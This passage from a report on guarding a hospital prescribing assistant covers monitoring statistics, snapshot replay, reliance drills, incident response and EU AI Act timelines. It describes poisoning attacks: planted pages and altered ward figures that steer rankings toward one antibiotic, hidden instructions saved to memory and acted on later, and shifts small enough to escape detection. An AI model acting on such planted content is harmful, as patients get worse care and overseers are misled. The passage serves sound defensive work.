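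| Doubt about the figures | "Switches away from B last week: 12 in the ward feed, 16 in the prescribing system" | Untested |
| What would change the answer | "Without unapproved pages, A ranks first" | Untested |

To produce the last line, the assistant must answer a second time without the unapproved pages. They should all be removed together, because if only one of two planted pages were removed, the other could still produce the same answer. Removing them also frees places in the search results, so the dosing table can reappear and provide the conflicting evidence that was missing. The assistant could run a similar test using ward figures from a clean snapshot instead of the live ones.

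This comparison could also reduce the number of warnings. Many harmless questions will retrieve an unapproved page, and doctors would soon ignore a warning that appeared every time. The screen could give the origin of each page in small print and display the warning only if an unapproved page changes the first choice. This method would still miss false pages that had been approved, and any notes or summaries of planted pages if the record of their origin had been lost.

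The screen doesn't show a confidence percentage, because poisoning can raise it and people disagree about what it means. A steered assistant may also leave the right drug off the shortlist, so the software should build the list from both the normal run and the run without unapproved pages. If the normal run returns only drug B and the other returns only drug A, the doctor sees both.

The trials above tested parts of this design separately, mostly on people outside medicine and without poisoned documents. A hospital could test the whole screen on simulated patients, showing it to half the doctors and a plain ranking based on the same planted page to the rest. If each doctor made one decision, about 140 in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in choices of B from 35% to 20%. The trial should also include clean cases, to measure how much longer doctors take with the screen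 and how often it leads them to reject good advice.

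## Monitoring recommendations over time and responding to an alarm

One doctor's 20 patients give only weak evidence of steering, but the hospital can count recommendations across all its doctors. Suppose 20 doctors each ask the assistant about 20 patients with urinary infections. With clean inputs, B comes first for about 80 of the 400 patients, and chance would rarely push the count above 100. The steering raises the count to about 140, which chance can't plausibly explain.

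Incident reports are a poor substitute for such a count because someone has to notice an incident before reporting it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST review based on three workshops and 87 papers, cites other researchers who doubt that reports can capture harm "distributed across thousands of people and potentially unobservable at the individual level".

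### How many recommendations it takes

The simplest monitor records which drug the assistant ranks first and compares B's share in two periods. At 5% significance, the test raises a false alarm in 5% of comparisons when nothing has changed. At 80% power, it detects a real change of a stated size 80% of the time. The number of recommendations needed in each period is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

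Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares before and after the change, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 from the power. For the rise from 35% to 47.6% in the study of drug advertisements, the numerator is 7.85 × (0.2275 + 0.2494) = 3.74 and the denominator is 0.126² = 0.0159, so n is about 236.

The last column below assumes that doctors ask 40 such questions a week:

| B's share before | B's share after | Recommendations per period | Weeks per period |
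|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 136 | 3.4 |
| 35% | 47.6% | 236 | 5.9 |
| 35% | 40% | about 1,470 | 37 |
| 35% | 37% | about 9,000 | 226 |

Because the formula squares the difference, halving the shift roughly quadruples the number of recommendations needed to detect it. A seller who settled for two extra patients in a hundred could go undetected at one hospital for more than four years. A vendor that monitored 50 such hospitals together would collect the 9,000 recommendations needed in less than five weeks. However, pooling helps only if the hospitals share the corrupted source. If someone has altered the ward figures at just one hospital, data from the other 49 dilute the signal.

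The formula also assumes the recommendations are independent. If they come in groups of ten, each from one doctor, with a correlation of 0.05 within each group, the hospital needs 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as many recommendations, or about 342 instead of 236. Running the test every week would cause two or three false alarms a year for each drug, so a CUSUM is better suited to frequent checks.

The software also has to recognise a drug by whichever name the answer uses. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) counted the mental health treatments that 41 models recommended in 35,055 answers to fixed case descriptions. Of the 5,974 answers that named the antidepressant sertraline, 4,555 never used its brand name, Zoloft, so a search for "Zoloft" would have missed about three-quarters of them. The brand name appeared in 16.5% of the sertraline answers when a clinician asked and 35.3% when a patient did. A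 monitor that searched only for brand names could therefore report a rise in recommendations for a drug just because more patients had started to use the system.

### When the change is legitimate

B's share can also rise because the patients have changed. In this example, the assistant treats each kind of patient exactly as before:

| Patients | B ranked first | Number per 100 patients before | Number per 100 patients after |
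|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy kidneys | 60% | 50 | 75 |
| Weak kidneys | 10% | 50 | 25 |

B's overall share rises from 35% to 47.5%, almost the same rise as in the advertisement study. The hospital can rule out this explanation by comparing B's share separately among patients with healthy kidneys and patients with weak ones. Each group is smaller than the whole, so the comparison takes longer.

A new guideline, a shortage of A or a new version of the language model could raise B's share in both groups. Staff therefore need a dated list of such events to compare with the counts. A matching date suggests a cause but does not prove it, because an attacker could plant a page in the same week a real guideline appears.

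The comparison also needs a baseline from before the inputs were corrupted. If the planted page arrived before the hospital began counting, there may be no rise to detect. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe asked whether anyone had established any performance baselines.

### Replaying fixed questions

Replay removes changes in the patients from the comparison by putting the same questions to the live assistant and to a copy that runs on a clean snapshot:

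1. Pharmacists write, say, 200 fictitious cases that resemble the hospital's patients, and keep the wording fixed.
2. The software team freezes a checked copy of the documents, ward figures and saved notes, and records a hash of each. The copy runs on the same model version and settings as the live assistant.
3. Each week, a script puts every case to both versions several times, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. It records the most common first choice.
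4. Staff count the cases in which the two versions disagree, and note which drug each version prefers.
5. If the disagreements favour one drug, the team replaces the snapshot's documents, figures and notes with the live ones, separately and in combination, to find which of them changes the answers.

Suppose the live version and the snapshot disagree about B in 24 of the 200 cases, with the live version ranking B first in 20 of them and the snapshot in 4. If each disagreement were equally likely to be in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.15% of the time. At this rate of disagreement, detecting the shift of eight percentage points with 80% power takes about 145 cases. Comparing two periods of ordinary use would take about 580 recommendations from each period.

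This works even if nobody suspects a particular document, because the snapshot leaves out everything that arrived later. It also leaves out genuine updates, so the team needs another copy that receives only approved changes. Any difference between that copy and the live system must come from something unapproved.

Replay can't detect corruption that was already in the snapshot, a false page that someone approved, or a bias from the model's training, since both versions share them. It also misses a page aimed at questions unlike the 200 cases. If the team replaces the snapshot often, a comparison with last week's copy would barely show small repeated changes like those in *Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop*. The team should keep old snapshots and replay some cases against them.

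### Test questions with known answers

Staff can also test the assistant without a snapshot, using questions to which they know the answer:

1. Pharmacists write cases in which one option is clearly wrong, such as B for a patient whose kidneys are too weak for it.
2. A script asks these questions through ordinary user accounts, under fictitious patients for whom the pharmacy system will not dispense drugs.
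3. The script checks each answer against the key and saves the passages that the assistant retrieved.
4. A pharmacist reviews the wrong answers, and updates the key when guidance changes.

If a planted page corrupts 10% of such answers, a hospital that asks 29 questions has a 95% chance of getting at least one corrupted answer. If it corrupts 1%, the hospital needs about 300. A clean assistant also makes mistakes, so staff should compare the number of wrong answers with the usual number.

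The main gap in monitoring, which the seller of B would use, is that a choice between three defensible antibiotics has no single correct answer to check against. Rao and colleagues list the lack of reliable reference answers among the main barriers to monitoring in general. Pharmacists can partly get around this by comparing the assistant's answers for two fictitious patients who differ only in kidney function. The assistant should not recommend B more strongly for the patient with weak kidneys. This test would still miss a page that makes the assistant favor B more for every patient.

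### A second assistant with separate sources

Another assistant can act as a reference if it draws on different inputs, such as another vendor's documents and usage figures from the prescribing system. The hospital runs the comparison as follows:

1. Send both assistants the same questions for a month or two, and record how often they agree.
2. Record which drug each prefers when they disagree.
3. Continue with a sample of real questions, and investigate if disagreements become more frequent or more one-sided.

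Suppose the assistants normally disagree about B in 12 of 100 cases, with each recommending it in 6 of those. If the hospital's assistant later recommends B in 21 of the disagreements and the other assistant in 5, the inputs to one of them have probably changed. The comparison doesn't show which, because the other vendor may have been slower to add a genuine guideline.

Truly separate products are hard to find. Two products may run on the same language model or collect pages from the same public website, and a page planted there could steer both. The NSA recommends combining several distinct models to protect against poisoned training data, because the malicious data may affect only some of them. That reasoning fails when the models share their data.

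### Checking decisions against outcomes

Patients' health provides a test that doesn't depend on any document or model. An outcome audit has four steps:

1. Choose an outcome and a date for measuring it, such as whether the infection has cleared after two weeks.
2. Draw a random sample of past decisions, including some in which the doctor rejected the assistant's advice.
3. Take the outcomes from laboratory results or follow-up visits, not from the ward feed that the attacker may have altered.
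4. Compare patients who took A with similar patients who took B, allowing for differences in age, kidney function and severity.

This audit can reveal that B works badly even if the snapshot, the guideline and the model all favour it, but it needs many patients. Suppose treatment fails for 10% of patients on A and 12% on B. Detecting that difference by comparing the drugs directly takes about 3,800 patients on each. Steering that moves 15 in every 100 patients from A to B raises the hospital's overall failure rate by only 0.3 percentage points, and detecting that rise takes about 160,000 patients in each period.

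If B works as well as A but costs more, tracking patients' health will not expose the problem, so the audit should include cost. Health results also arrive only after the harm has occurred. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who found that the true outcomes needed to monitor deployed systems are often late, expensive or unavailable. The audit is more useful for severe harms that are normally rare. A cluster of kidney injuries among patients on B could justify an investigation long before cure rates could be compared statistically.

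### Drills, reports and unaided decisions

None of these checks involve the doctors, who may notice things that no script checks for. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose testing people the way companies test staff with fake scam emails. In a reliance drill, testers deliberately put a mistake into the AI's output and record whether the user rejects it. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem the person would have solved better alone.

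Their medical example is an AI that drafts doctors' emails to patients. The drill would run in five steps:

1. Choose a mistake that is easy to miss but could affect a patient's health.
2. Assess the risk. The software can block all outgoing email during the drill, and doctors can suspend drills when a message is urgent.
3. Insert the mistake without warning, for example in one of every 1,000 drafts.
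4. Check for side effects, such as anxious staff, excessive distrust of the AI or a move to unmonitored AI tools, and talk to the doctor afterwards.
5. Correct over-reliance, beginning with a simple warning and moving to training if it continues.

A doctor who sends 20 such emails a day would face a drill about once every 50 working days, or four or five times a year. That is too few drills to judge one doctor, since a doctor who catches 80% of mistakes would catch five in a row only a third of the time. Across 200 doctors, the hospital would get roughly 900 results a year, enough to estimate the overall catch rate to within about three percentage points.

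Nobody yet knows whether drills make people more careful. Hunter and colleagues proposed but did not run a trial in which about 150 medical students would answer questions alone, with AI help, or with AI help and one or two drills followed by feedback. The trial would also show whether the drills make students reject too much good advice.

In a drill for steering, the test page should contradict the dosing table. If the page only recommends B for a patient who could reasonably take it, a doctor who agrees has done nothing wrong. The team should run the drill on a separate copy of the assistant, so that the false page never enters the live corpus or the saved notes. The team should also leave drill cases out of its counts of recommendations, and record both whether the doctor rejected the advice and whether they reported the problem.

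Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) argue in *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* that users check less carefully after a run of accurate advice and can then miss a serious error. In their simulations, well-timed attacks had more influence with fewer alterations. Although the users were simulated, the result is a reason to hold some drills after a long quiet period.

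Doctors need an easy way to report odd answers. Participants in the workshops described by Rao and colleagues expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy, and did not know where to report odd model behaviour as opposed to a security flaw. A button on the assistant's screen could send the question, the answer and the retrieved passages to one team. The doctor shouldn't have to name a cause, since physicians in Barrit and colleagues' experiment who noticed something odd seldom suspected steering. If the team reads all the reports, it could notice that several doctors in different wards had complained about the same page.

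The hospital can also have doctors answer a random share of questions, say a tenth, without the ranking. The patients in the aided and unaided groups should then be similar, so changes in the patient mix over time won't distort the comparison. Suppose doctors choose B for 20% of patients without the ranking and 35% with it. Detecting this gap would take about 65 unaided decisions and 585 aided ones, or about 16 weeks at 40 questions a week.

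The gap measures the assistant's influence, which may be good. A gap is suspicious if it was much smaller when the inputs were known to be clean. Doctors who have followed steered advice for months may choose B out of habit even without seeing the ranking, which would narrow the gap. Since withholding good advice could harm patients, the hospital could record the doctor's unaided choice and then show the ranking before the prescription goes through.

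### From the alarm to the patients

Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that it was often unclear what to do after a monitor found an anomaly. Many alarms will be false, so the response should depend on how much harm each step would do if the alarm were false. Copying the logs harms no patient, so staff can do it after every alarm. Going back to older documents removes genuine safety notices issued since then, so unless patients are in immediate danger, it needs stronger evidence, such as a replay that supports the alarm.

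The team copies the evidence before anyone repairs the system, because a repair can overwrite it. The copy should include the questions, the retrieved passages and their versions, the ward figures at the time, the saved notes, the model version, the ranking on the screen and the doctor's decision. These records are often stored in several systems, so the hospital needs a shared case number and synchronised clocks to join them. They also contain patient data, so the hospital needs to restrict who may read them.

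Saved notes make the investigation harder because the cause may be much older than the effect. Microsoft describes a hypothetical attack in which an assistant reads hidden instructions in a document and acts on them days later, in an unrelated conversation. Microsoft's Copilot now records each memory update in the organisation's audit logs. Microsoft says the goal is to trace a memory from the source document to the answers it later influences.

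Logs also have to go back far enough. Microsoft's published sample searches for links that plant memories in an AI assistant cover a week of events, or up to 30 days of raw data. One lists the users who clicked. If a pharmacist clicked such a link in January and the alarm came in April, a 30-day log would no longer contain the click, although the planted memory could still be steering answers.

The next step is to freeze ingestion by stopping the nightly job, uploads to the shared folder and the saving of new notes. The ward feed can keep collecting figures, but the assistant should stop using them. A pharmacist needs a way to add urgent notices by hand during the freeze, or a drug recall might not reach the doctors.

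The team then restores a snapshot from before the attack. To find when the shift appeared, it replays the middle snapshot, discards the half that can't contain the change, and repeats. If the shift appeared on a single day, six replays are enough to search 64 daily snapshots. If the attacker moved the figures a little each day, this search won't find a clear starting date, and the team should restore an older copy or turn off the ranking until it has checked the inputs.

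The team also has to remove any notes or summaries that the assistant saved from the planted page, and close the route the page came through. After finding one altered input, the team should keep looking for others. In *Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop*, coordinated tampering with both a clinic's documentation and its billing codes caused 1.55 times as much error as tampering with one of them. Prescriptions of B made during the attack belong in the stock records, but the assistant should not count them in B's favour.

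To list the affected decisions, the team finds every answer that used the corrupted inputs and reruns those questions on the restored inputs. Suppose the assistant answered 1,000 questions during the attack and ranked B first in 350 of them, but ranks B first in only 200 on clean inputs. The steering added about 150 recommendations of B, but the rerun can't identify them all with certainty because the model's answers vary. It is safer to review every patient who received B after the assistant used the planted page, starting with those who have weak kidneys or are still taking the drug.

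Traceback can help identify the responsible passage, but the hospital shouldn't wait for it before contacting patients at risk. The doctor tells the patient that corrupted information influenced the advice, what harm is possible, and whether a blood test or a different drug is needed. The hospital should also tell doctors who relied on the assistant, so they don't take their recent experience as proof that B works better. It should warn the vendor and any other hospital that uses the same source.

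### What guidance and law require

In the United States, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) defines the types of attack and describes ways to reduce them. NIST calls this guidance voluntary, so hospitals don't have to follow it. The 2026 review by Rao and colleagues doesn't set a standard either, and it describes validated methods for monitoring deployed AI as still at an early stage.

The 2025 guidance on AI data security from the NSA and its partner agencies also consists of recommendations. Several would help after an alarm:

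- Keep a signed record of data changes to which people can add but from which they can't delete, so that nobody can alter the data alone without leaving a trace.
- Use hashes to check that stored data and data in transit have not changed.
- Have whoever revises a dataset sign the new version.
- Monitor both inputs and outputs, continuously in high-stakes fields such as healthcare.

The European Union's AI Act will impose binding duties on high-risk systems. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee, override and stop them. It also requires providers to take account of automation bias. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Documents planted in a search collection arguably count as such inputs,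 although the article doesn't mention them.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both:

| High-risk system | When Articles 14 and 15 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and credit assessment | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
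| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if already in use |

The National Law Review places medical devices in the second row, so 2028 is the likely date for the hospital assistant if EU law treats it as a high-risk device. The amended law also lets the European Commission limit particular requirements where medical device law already gives equivalent protection. An assistant that a hospital buys before August 2028 and never substantially redesigns may be exempt from both articles, until at least 2030 if the hospital counts as a public authority and indefinitely otherwise.

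Organisations that provide or use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. The 2026 amendment softened this duty, which had been to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. Providers of high-risk AI will also need a system and a plan for monitoring their products after sale. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the Commission must publish guidance with a template for that plan by 2 September 2027.
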